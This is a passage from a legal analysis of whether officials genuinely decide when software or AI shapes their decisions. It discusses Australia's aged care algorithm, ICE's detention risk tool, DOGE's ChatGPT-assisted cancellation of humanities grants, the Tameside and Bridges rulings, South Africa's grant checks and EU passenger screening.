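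No court appears to have ruled on this arrangement, but it is probably lawful if the department has read the Rules correctly. Authority, one of the four conditions for a real decision, is entirely missing. More information or time would not make up for it, because the delegate would still have to approve the same class. At the Senate inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked the department what the assessors were for. According to The Medical Republic's summary of what the inquiry heard, they are there to run the algorithm.

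Assessors still exercise some judgment. Someone has to decide whether a woman who says she manages her own shower really does, and the algorithm depends on the answer. An assessor who thinks the resulting class is wrong can't change it, but she can revise a borderline answer until a better class appears. If assessors did this, the data would look tidy and show no overrides, and the department wouldn't know it had lost the consistency it wanted. Overrides with written reasons would at least leave a record of where assessors disagreed with the algorithm.

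Older people would still have some grounds for challenge. They could argue that the assessor or the program made a mistake, so the class isn't the one the Rules require. They could also argue that the Rules themselves are unlawful, either because the Act doesn't authorise them or because no reasonable minister could have made them. The last argument is roughly the one that succeeded against the Universal Credit regulations in *Johnson*, but it is hard to win.

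A third ground would rely on an apparent conflict in the department's own explanation. The department justifies having no override by saying that the Rules prescribe the result, yet its official wrote that the equations for the third stage are not in the Rules. Unless the Rules give those equations legal force in some other way, a claimant could argue that the law fixes only part of the calculation, and a court could ask who chose the rest and under what power. The department may well have an answer in the legal advice it withheld.

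### Bills to restore or extend human control

In 2026 Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, introduced a bill in the Senate to restore the human override, according to Aged Care Guide. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. According to the campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

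After the Ombudsman's report, a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The committee found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care and driving up costs. This went further than the Ombudsman, who had not tested the scoring.

An override would bring back the legal questions that the Rules now exclude. If delegates could override the algorithm, a delegate who always accepted its class could be fettering their discretion. If the department monitored overrides and warned organisations through their contracts that they were departing from the algorithm too often, a claimant could argue that it was dictating decisions that Parliament had given to the delegates.

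The government is moving in a different direction on disability. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with significant disabilities. According to Open Forum, its reforms are a closer parallel to aged care than Robodebt is, because they also use scoring tools to turn a person's disability into numbers. Weisenberger (2026) argues in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* that algorithmic control of NDIS care will damage people's lives. A 2026 bill on the scheme would reportedly also allow computers to make discretionary decisions.

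If so, it would go further than the aged care legislation, which removed the choice and then automated what was left. If a statute kept the discretion but gave it to a program, a court would face the harder problem of deciding whether a program can weigh circumstances its designers never thought of, and whether a department that sets the program's criteria in advance has fettered the discretion before anyone applies.

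The independent MP Kate Chaney has proposed a bill of safeguards for automated decisions, which would also need the government's votes to pass the House. The government has its own plans, led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Any such law will have to define which decisions it covers. If it covers only decisions that a computer makes, it will protect older people under the department's December 2025 account of the IAT, in which the algorithm decides. It might not protect them under the October account, in which a delegate decides but must accept the class the algorithm assigns.

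## Detention decisions and grant terminations in the United States

The law doesn't let Australia's aged care assessors change their algorithm's result. American officials more often have the formal power to disagree with their software, but anyone who suspects they never used that power has to prove it. The US Supreme Court requires an official who decides a case to consider it, but discourages judges from asking the official whether they did.

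### The duty to consider and the presumption of regularity

In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing their arguments or reading the evidence, relying on conversations with his staff. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this was true. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." The Secretary did not have to attend the hearing, and staff could take and analyse the evidence, but he had to weigh the evidence that justified the order himself.

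At the trial that followed, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the huge record, read the briefs and talked to his staff. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck the order down because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case, but it did not ask how thoroughly the Secretary had done these things. The dispute returned to the Court in 1941, after a trial judge had let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that nobody cross-examines judges about how they reached their judgments, and that courts owe officials the same respect.

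Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a highway through a park in Memphis without giving reasons. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Supreme Court applied the presumption but still required a searching review, based on the material the Secretary had in front of him and not on statements written for the lawsuit. If an official has made formal findings, a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before a judge will question the official, but without findings, such questioning may be the only way to review the decision.

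An official who approves a computer's recommendation without opening the file leaves the same record as one who read everything and agreed, and courts resolve the doubt in the agency's favour under the presumption of regularity. A challenger could rebut the presumption by questioning the official, but judges normally allow that only if she has strong evidence of misconduct.

The exception in *Overton Park* helps people challenge decisions that came without an explanation. Where software drafts the reasons, as it does for referees in Nevada's benefit appeals, a challenger would face what look like formal findings.

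*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a simpler program that the Social Security Administration's disability examiners must use. It takes them through the legal test screen by screen and produces the explanation that judges later read. If the screens make a legitimate line of reasoning hard to reach, it will be missing from the explanation, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option. The agency once reconfigured the program to stop examiners from relying on a particular rule, without amending the regulation. It said it was preventing inadvertent use, so it may only have been correcting a common mistake, but the example shows how easily an agency can change what its officials are able to write.

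### The risk tool that stopped recommending release

When Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, in most cases the statute says the government "may" detain or release them while the case continues. The Supreme Court has read similar wording to require "some level of individualized determination". An ICE officer can release someone who satisfies the officer that they are not dangerous and will attend their hearings.

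Since 2013, ICE officers have used a rules-based scoring program called the Risk Classification Assessment. It originally had four possible outputs: release on a promise to appear, release on bond, detention without bond, and referral to a supervisor. Lawyers for two detainees alleged that ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, which left detention as the only outcome the program could recommend. Officers could still order release.

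The detainees sued ICE's New York office on behalf of everyone in their position. The statute bars courts from reviewing an officer's discretionary judgment about a particular detainee, so they challenged what they said was an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, the federal trial judge in New York (Hellerstein, 2020) relied on an analysis of ICE's own data by David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Hausman compared the periods before and after 6 June 2017, both for everyone the office dealt with and for people whom the tool had rated as low on both danger and flight risk.

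| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released | 16% | under 2% |
| Everyone: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low risk: released | 40% | 3% |
| Low risk: bond set | 7% | 1% |
| Low risk: detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

ICE denied having a no-release policy and did not argue that one would be lawful. It said that a supervisor made the final decision after using the tool and that officers considered each person individually. The case therefore depended on whether the figures proved that the policy existed.

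ICE pointed out that the tool had increasingly referred cases to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often. Hellerstein replied that neither fact explained why so many more people stayed in detention. More frequent departures from a tool's recommendations do not by themselves show independent judgment. Few of the departures after June 2017 can have favoured the detainee, since the New York office released or set bond for only 113 people in more than two years.

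ICE also argued that most of the people it arrested in 2019 had convictions or pending charges. That might have justified a low release rate, but it could explain the sudden fall only if the mix of people ICE arrested had changed in 2017, which ICE didn't claim. The evidence suggested that arrests of people with no criminal background had gone up. A senior ICE official swore that there was no policy. Hellerstein acknowledged that courts owe agencies deference, but held that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

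Other courts had reasoned the same way. In a 1994 case, the federal communications regulator had applied its schedule of fines in over 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight. The court treated the schedule as binding, regardless of what the regulator called it.

The figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the software. Before June 2017, the New York office released or set bond for 3,946 people, and the tool had rated only 409 of them as low risk on both counts. Officers had been willing to release people whom the tool rated as riskier, so losing its release recommendation should not have stopped them. Talbert mentions a study estimating that the change to the tool halved releases. If that holds for New York, the change explains only part of the fall from 29 per cent to under 2 per cent, and the rest most likely came from what managers wanted. Hellerstein did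 not need to separate the two causes, and said only that the tool "seems to have been modified".

### What the injunction changed

Hellerstein ruled at a telephone hearing on 31 March 2020 and published his reasons on 4 May. He ordered the New York office not to treat people more strictly than it had before 6 June 2017. Because this was a preliminary injunction, he found only that the detainees were likely to prove the policy existed.

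Hellerstein refused a related request from the detainees, who also argued that ICE ignored disabilities when it decided whom to hold. They had no data on this, and he accepted ICE's statement that it did consider disabilities. He disbelieved the agency elsewhere in the case, where there were figures.

The judge's order did not mention the tool. In December 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union, which represented the detainees, asked him to enforce the order. According to NYCLU (2020), an ICE witness had testified that the agency had not changed any substantive policy or practice to comply, and it was still using the altered tool. This is one side's account of a disputed matter, but later events give it some support. ICE signed a settlement in 2022 and agreed to give everyone it covered a fair chance of release (The Bronx Defenders, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*). The detainees'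 lawyers went back to court in March 2025 because ICE's own data suggested that the office was still releasing almost nobody, and a judge has since ordered ICE to comply.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, also relies on human review outside the courts. A White House memo of April 2025 requires federal agencies to take extra precautions, such as impact assessments and appeals, with "high-impact" AI. The memo defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, reports that DHS has kept several enforcement tools out of this category because a person reviews the output before anyone acts. One of them is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy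 group Democracy Forward, objects that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

She is persuasive about the tower. She is probably also right in her broader claim that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it, but that doesn't settle much, because a minor influence is not the principal basis for a decision. The New York officers who released thousands of people the tool had not rated as low risk must have had other reasons.

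### Who chose the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds historical research, books, archives and museum projects. In the first days of April 2025, letters bearing the name of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. The grant holders sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), a judge of the same New York court as Hellerstein, had to decide whether McDonald had really terminated the grants.

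Congress authorized the agency's chairperson to award grants, but the chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities. The agency rarely terminated grants. A senior official who had worked there for about two decades could remember only "a couple" of cases, and in those the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

Early in 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "gender ideology" and similar causes. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March they met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit the president had set up in his executive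 office. Both men were in their twenties and had never administered grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

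The output was "yes" for a project on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, but also for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for old recordings of Boston Pops concerts. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons its users seemed to want. The wording of the question alone may explain these outputs, because it asked whether a project related "at all", and almost any humanities project has some relation to culture, identity or inclusion. A more capable model might have avoided the oddest answers, but it would still have been answering Fox's question instead of the one Congress had set.

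Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in the final lists. The lists named about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon found that DOGE had marked 1,057 grants as related to DEI and terminated them for that reason alone.

### What the agency head considered

McDonald saw the lists but did not know that ChatGPT had produced many of the explanations on them. He later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the job. When lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that some of the explanations made no sense.

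McDonald had objected at the time, though not very forcefully. On 31 March, Fox told him that there was "pressure from the top" and that he should let Fox and Cavanaugh know if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later admitted that they had been under no such pressure from the White House and had claimed it to hurry McDonald along. On 1 April, McDonald emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects whose explanations showed no DEI component, but added that "as you've made clear, it's your decision" whether to stop the funding. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had both rejected McDonald's recommendation.

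Fox sent the letters from an email account outside the agency. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name but had not typed the signature, and he presumed DOGE staff had typed it.

This weakened the government's argument that DOGE had advised and McDonald had decided. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but he couldn't explain why some grants had been kept and others terminated. McMahon found that the documents overwhelmingly contradicted him. "His signature did not transform DOGE's decision into an NEH decision," she wrote.

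The government's strongest reply is that an official who gives in to pressure has still decided. Presidents often pressure agency heads, and McDonald could have refused to put his name to the decision. A judge asked to decide a case without a trial would also usually leave it for trial to settle whether a sworn witness is telling the truth. But McDonald's email makes this reply hard to accept, because in it he described the decision as somebody else's rather than agreeing to make it himself.

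### The ruling of May 2026

McMahon ruled for the grant-holders on 7 May 2026. She held that DOGE had no statutory power to choose or terminate the grants, that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that they violated the constitutional protection of free speech because DOGE had picked out grants for the views it thought they expressed. She declared the terminations void, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. This was a trial court's judgment, and the government had 60 days to appeal.

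In a separate case about public access to DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". The president's orders also left terminations to the head of each agency, in consultation with DOGE. Once the evidence showed that DOGE had made the decisions, the government could not point to any law that allowed DOGE to make them.

If McDonald had gone through the list and chosen the same grants himself, this ground would have been much weaker. The constitutional grounds would have remained, because an agency head may not cancel grants for their viewpoint, however carefully he reviews each grant.

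The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon dismissed this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool and written the question, and the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. She treated the output as the government's own. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the Tax Office successfully disowned a computer-generated letter because its officer had never reached the conclusion in it. The two rulings answer different legal questions, but they suggest that an agency will find it easier to disown a computer output that benefits someone than its own use of a computer to harm someone.

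McMahon did not decide the claim that would have tested human review of AI most directly. The grant-holders had also argued that terminating grants in bulk, without considering them individually, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on judicial review of federal agencies. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim, and she did not need to rule on it. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether an official who does have the power to terminate grants makes a lawful decision by adopting a chatbot's answers wholesale.

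### How the two failures differ

ICE officers kept the legal power to release people even after their agency stopped the software from recommending release. The evidence suggests that their office also stopped wanting releases. Hellerstein did not find that any particular officer had failed to think about a case. An officer might have read every file, concluded that a detainee was harmless and still ordered detention because that had become the office's practice.

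No software limited McDonald's choices. He formed a view about some of the grants and objected, but Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. The housing minister in *Lavender*, by contrast, had at least adopted his own policy of deferring to a colleague. McMahon's ruling on who held the power would have been the same if Fox had drawn up his list by hand. It applies to AI because it depends on who settled the outcome, regardless of the tools they used or whose name was on the letter.

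The case involved two layers of human review, and neither worked. Fox was supposed to check ChatGPT's answers, and McDonald was supposed to check Fox's lists. Each could have claimed that the other had exercised judgment. If everyone assumes that someone else has read the file, several reviewers may scrutinise a model's output less than one person who is solely responsible for the decision.

McDonald also had little of the information or time he needed to judge the lists. He didn't know where the explanations came from, and he received the lists only days before the letters went out. Reading about each of the 1,477 grants for just five minutes would have taken him about three working weeks. But more information and time would have helped him little while Fox and Cavanaugh could reject his conclusions. Similarly, ICE officers with ample time would still have worked in an office that expected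 detention.

### What evidence overcame the presumption

The presumption of regularity protects an agency until there is clear evidence against it. In *Velesaca* that evidence was statistical. Nobody had to question an officer about their reasoning, so the 1941 *Morgan* ruling was not an obstacle. The figures were convincing because they covered thousands of decisions, showed an abrupt change and came from ICE itself. According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, ICE denied the group's freedom of information request for the data, and the group had to sue to obtain them.

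The grant-holders relied on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, including McDonald's account of how the terminations came about. This was close to the kind of questioning Frankfurter had disapproved of, and it became possible because the government's first account of its decision gave so little detail. The government produced 27 documents and presented them as the complete record, but they did not show who had selected the grants or how, and they did not mention ChatGPT. In December 2025, McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the grant-holders to gather evidence. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents.

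She drew on *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. The Court said that accepting such a reason would make judicial review an "empty ritual".

McMahon ruled differently on the same claim once she had seen the evidence. In 2025, before the government had disclosed any of it, she held that the grant-holders had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE had acted without authority. A year later, the law was the same but she had seen McDonald's email, and she found the claim proved without needing a trial.

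Fox's use of ChatGPT helped the grant-holders in one respect, because he kept his question and its answers in a spreadsheet. An official who approves a list after skimming it leaves no such record. Whether future challengers have similar evidence depends on whether agencies keep their prompts and outputs and whether judges order their disclosure.

Suing as groups also helped both the detainees and the grant-holders. A single detainee would have had no release rate to compare with the refusal, and a single grant-holder would have found it harder to persuade a judge to open the agency's files. The statistics were evidence that the New York office had stopped releasing people, but not that an officer had ignored any particular detainee's circumstances. Hellerstein's order therefore released nobody and left the same office to decide each case again under its older, less strict practice.

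## What the official must know about the system (Tameside and Bridges)

Michael McDonald looked through the lists of humanities grants without knowing that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations on them. Judge McMahon didn't have to decide whether his ignorance mattered, because she found that other people had chosen the grants. In English law, an official who does make the decision can still lose in court for breaching the duty to inquire, or *Tameside* duty, by not finding out enough first. This duty is especially useful to people whose cases an official has reviewed, since the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR don't apply once human involvement is meaningful.

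### The Tameside grammar schools

In the 1970s the council in Tameside, near Manchester, agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, and the Secretary of State for Education approved the scheme. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had to select pupils for them before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State could intervene if the council was acting unreasonably, and he ordered it to carry out the original scheme.

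The House of Lords ruled against the minister in 1976 (the case is usually cited as 1977). Huq explains that Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

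Software can lead an official to ask the wrong question or to decide without enough information. Suppose a program trained on past disability claims predicts whether officers would have refused a given claim. Under the statute, the officer must decide whether the claimant meets the conditions for the benefit. If she treats these as the same question, she has asked the wrong one. If she asks the right question but doesn't know how reliably the prediction indicates eligibility, she may not have the information she needs to answer it.

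### How much inquiry is enough

Courts give authorities wide discretion over how much to find out before deciding. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the claimants argued that the Justice Secretary should have consulted more widely before allowing Richard III's remains to be reburied in Leicester, and they lost. The court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into and how far to go. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, which is a version of the *Wednesbury* test for unreasonable decisions. A claimant must therefore show that the missing information was so central that the decision was irrational without it, not just that further inquiries would have been sensible.

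A department that tests its software poorly is therefore legally safer than one that doesn't test it at all. But *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* notes that, although *Wednesbury* claims have a reputation for failing, claimants have successfully used the duty to inquire in cases about planning, homelessness, tax and housing for asylum seekers. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that it has the relevant information. On that reasoning, an official who uses a score to judge someone's character needs to know more about the system than one who uses a program to work out someone's age.

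### When a summary leaves something out

Busy officials rarely read everything. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), the High Court of Australia considered a decision to grant Aboriginal claimants land in the Northern Territory where a mining company had an interest in a uranium deposit. A commissioner had recommended the grant, but his report understated what the company stood to lose, partly because the company had been vague with him about the deposit. The company later wrote to the government to correct this. A new minister then took office and decided to grant the land, relying on a brief from his department that did not mention the correction.

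The company won because the statute required the minister to consider the harm a grant would cause, and the court held that he had to do so using the most current information his department had. He could rely on a summary, but if it left out something important that the law required him to consider, he had not considered it. It made no difference that he didn't know about the company's letters.

The court's reasoning does not depend on who prepared the summary, so it extends easily to summaries written by a language model. Britain's Home Office now gives asylum caseworkers one AI tool that summarises applicants' interviews and another that searches information about their home countries. Lawyers advising Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, assessed both tools in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). In the pilot, 9 per cent of the interview summaries were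 inaccurate, and the public can't tell whether the model invented facts or only summarised badly. The summaries don't link to the transcript. The Home Office doesn't tell applicants about the tool, so they can't point out its mistakes.

If a summary leaves out the arrest on which someone's claim depends, and the caseworker reads nothing else, the case looks very much like *Peko-Wallsend*. An English judge would reach the same result by slightly different reasoning, because an asylum caseworker must take everything material into account. The Home Office has said that caseworkers must still review the full transcript. If they do, a bad summary should do little harm, but summaries will also save them less time. The lawyers could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to review the transcript and were not satisfied that the system checks whether they do.

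The lawyers concluded that the Home Office is under a "heightened" *Tameside* duty. In their view, it should measure how often each tool is wrong, whether the tools are biased or make asylum decisions worse, and whether something other than AI would save as much time. It should also keep monitoring the tools after launch. The lawyers relied on public information and were writing for a campaigning organisation, and no court has yet tested their argument.

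### Facial recognition in Cardiff

The Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) is the closest an English appeal court has come to deciding what an authority must know about its software. The system had learned from large sets of faces, so it was much more like modern AI than a tax letter template or a benefits formula.

South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles at concerts, sporting events and busy streets. The software measured each passing face and compared it with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If two faces were similar enough, it alerted an operator, a police officer, who compared the two pictures. If the operator thought they showed different people, nothing more happened. Otherwise, officers nearby might approach the person. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around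 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had caught him twice, once in a Cardiff shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition.

Bridges won on three of his five grounds. The judges held that individual officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was defective as a result. The third successful ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges complained that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though he did not allege that it was.

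The lower court had found an "air of unreality" about this complaint. It called the operator's check an important failsafe, because the police took no action against anyone until an officer had personally concluded that the faces matched.

The Court of Appeal disagreed and gave three reasons in paragraph 185. First, the equality duty governs the process an authority follows, so a safeguard against bad outcomes doesn't satisfy it. Second, people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify strangers, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence. Third, the operator's check did not address the main complaint, which was that the force had no information of its own about possible bias.

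The last of these reasons matters well beyond equality law. An operator sees one pair of photographs at a time, so she can reject a bad match but can't tell whether the software produces more bad matches for Black women than for white men. She also never sees the people it fails to match. Finding bias requires someone to look for patterns across thousands of results.

### Why the police figures did not help

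One officer did look at the figures. He reviewed 290 alerts from mid-2017 to June 2018 and said he had seen no bias.

| | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |

Many of the false alerts for women involved two watchlist faces with features so generic that the software often matched them with other people. About 98 per cent of both the correct and the false alerts concerned people he classed as white north European.

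The judges explained in paragraph 191 why this was no answer. The officer knew who had triggered an alert but not who had walked past. Suppose the cameras had scanned 100,000 people, half of them women. The software would have wrongly flagged about one man in 400 and one woman in 600, a higher rate for men. If only a fifth of the crowd were women, as might happen at a football match, it would have wrongly flagged about one man in 650 and one woman in 240. The same 290 alerts fit both cases. The police couldn't work out which case was true because, to protect privacy, the system immediately deleted the data of anyone it didn't match.

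The force also relied on the supplier. One of its executives said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not decide between them, but held in paragraph 199 that the secrecy, though it might be understandable, did not enable a public authority to discharge its own non-delegable duty.

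This is hard on authorities that buy their software. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) observed that organisations using AI are often not in the best position to identify its risks, and called for responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. But the police in *Bridges* didn't need the supplier's secrets to test the software. They could have run it on photographs of volunteers whose identity, race and sex they knew, or paid an independent laboratory to do so. The duty requires only reasonable steps, and the court found that the force had not done all it reasonably could. The court also rejected the idea that the duty is lighter during a trial of the software, since a trial is a good time to gather this information.

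Bridges got a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, which was all the parties had asked for. The equality ruling would not help a claimant who complained that the software was equally unreliable for everyone, and that claimant would have to rely on *Tameside* instead.

### Whether Tameside reaches the software

Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system.

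Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, also wants a demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision, but he questions whether the *Wednesbury* standard is strong enough to enforce it. He suggests more searching review instead where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the standard is already flexible. If an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may be central to a rational decision, and failing to obtain it would then be unlawful under the ordinary test.

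Suppose a department tests a program on 500 old disability claims, finds that it gets 8 per cent wrong, and introduces it without checking whether the errors cluster in claims about mental illness. A judge applying *Plantagenet Alliance* might well say that a reasonable department could have decided not to investigate further. Huq could answer that this decision was irrational if officers were going to refuse claims largely on the basis of the program's output. On Craig's approach, the judge could find the inquiry inadequate without calling the department irrational.

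*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* gives Huq some support, since it describes a standard whose intensity already varies with the context. In asylum cases, where judges scrutinise decisions very closely, the two approaches would probably give the same result. The difference is larger for ordinary benefits, licences and tax, where Craig's worry is more convincing. Judges are reluctant to call a technical assessment irrational when they lack expertise, and a department that has done some testing can usually show them a document. *Bridges* also shows that courts can apply a stricter test, since the judges there asked whether the police had done what they reasonably could and didn't need to find irrationality.

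### Error rates, weak spots and inputs

An official needs to know how often the output in front of her is wrong, and she may not be able to work this out from a general accuracy figure. In *Bridges*, the police set a limit of one false alert for every 1,000 faces. If 50,000 people walk past and ten of them are on the watchlist, that limit allows 50 false alerts. Even if the software spots all ten, five out of six alerts could be wrong. Of the 290 alerts that a police officer reviewed, 208 were false. An operator who knows only the 1-in-1,000 limit may trust an alert that she would doubt if she knew how often alerts were wrong.

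The official also needs to know where the system is weak. South Wales Police normally kept children off its watchlists because the software was less accurate with young faces. A benefits officer who knew that a system handled rare illnesses or badly translated medical reports poorly could read those files in full and spend less time on the rest.

Finally, the official needs to know what the system looked at, because otherwise she can't tell how much weight to give a new letter from a claimant's doctor. The police operators in Bridges could see both photographs, which were all the evidence there was, but an official with only a risk score has nothing to compare it with.

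No individual officer can test a model, so the department has to test it and pass on the results. If a department knows that its program often misjudges epilepsy and doesn't tell the officer deciding an epileptic woman's claim, the officer is in a similar position to the minister in *Peko-Wallsend*, whose brief left out the company's correction. The comparison isn't exact, because the Australian statute required the minister to consider harm to the company, and few statutes mention error rates. A claimant would therefore have to persuade the court that the weakness was so relevant that the officer had to consider it.

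### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

Unreliable data can do as much damage as an unreliable model. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, is for adults with little or no income. Computers check each applicant against government databases and look at how much money has come into their bank account.

The bank check counts the money regardless of its purpose, so a loan, or cash held for a relative, can look like income. Under rules made in April 2022, the bank check also overrode the databases when they conflicted. According to the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. The new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, so automation can't explain the whole fall.

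The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. They cited a 2021 study that found that the unemployment data were more than a year old and suggested that the system wrongly rejected 35 per cent of eligible people. The Treasury replied that no other method could check incomes as reliably and that people could appeal against mistakes.

In January 2025 the judge, Leonard Twala, ruled against the government. He declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including, according to Wits University, those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. He also ordered the government to accept applications in person. allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold* reports that he said gifts and one-off payments must not count towards the income limit. The case was about the constitutional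 right to social assistance, not whether an official had really decided each claim, but it is still useful evidence of what goes wrong when nobody checks whether a bank balance is relevant to the legal test.

Appeals did not fix the problem because they were confined to the same data. The government conceded in court that applicants could not submit further evidence on appeal. Twala called the procedure too narrow and said it would need to allow new evidence and a complete rehearing. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that the claimants argued at a later hearing that 33 per cent of database checks were wrong and 99 per cent of appeals failed. That failure rate doesn't show whether the original refusals were right, since an appeal that looks at the same records will usually reach the same answer.

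Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, blame the wrongful exclusions on the lack of human review, without which the system misses the context of informal work. They are probably right, but a reviewer who saw only the same bank total would do no better than the computer. The reviewer would have to be able to ask the applicant where the money came from and act on the answer.

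The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges questioned whether online applications shut out people without phones or internet access (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, and the government has paused the policy meant to replace it until the judges decide.

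## What a human check must consist of (the EU air passenger data ruling, 2022)

South Africa's grant appeals failed partly because the reviewers could see only the records the computer had used. Judges usually consider a human check after it has gone wrong, so they rarely have reason to describe a good one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) described in some detail what the person checking the software must do in *Ligue des droits humains*, a June 2022 ruling on air passenger screening software.

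### How the screening works

An EU directive requires airlines to send national authorities the booking record of every passenger who flies between the EU and a country outside it. Governments may extend this to flights within the EU. The record can include the passenger's itinerary, payment details, baggage, seat and companions. In each country, a police-led passenger information unit runs every record through its software before the passenger arrives or leaves, even if no one suspects the passenger of anything.

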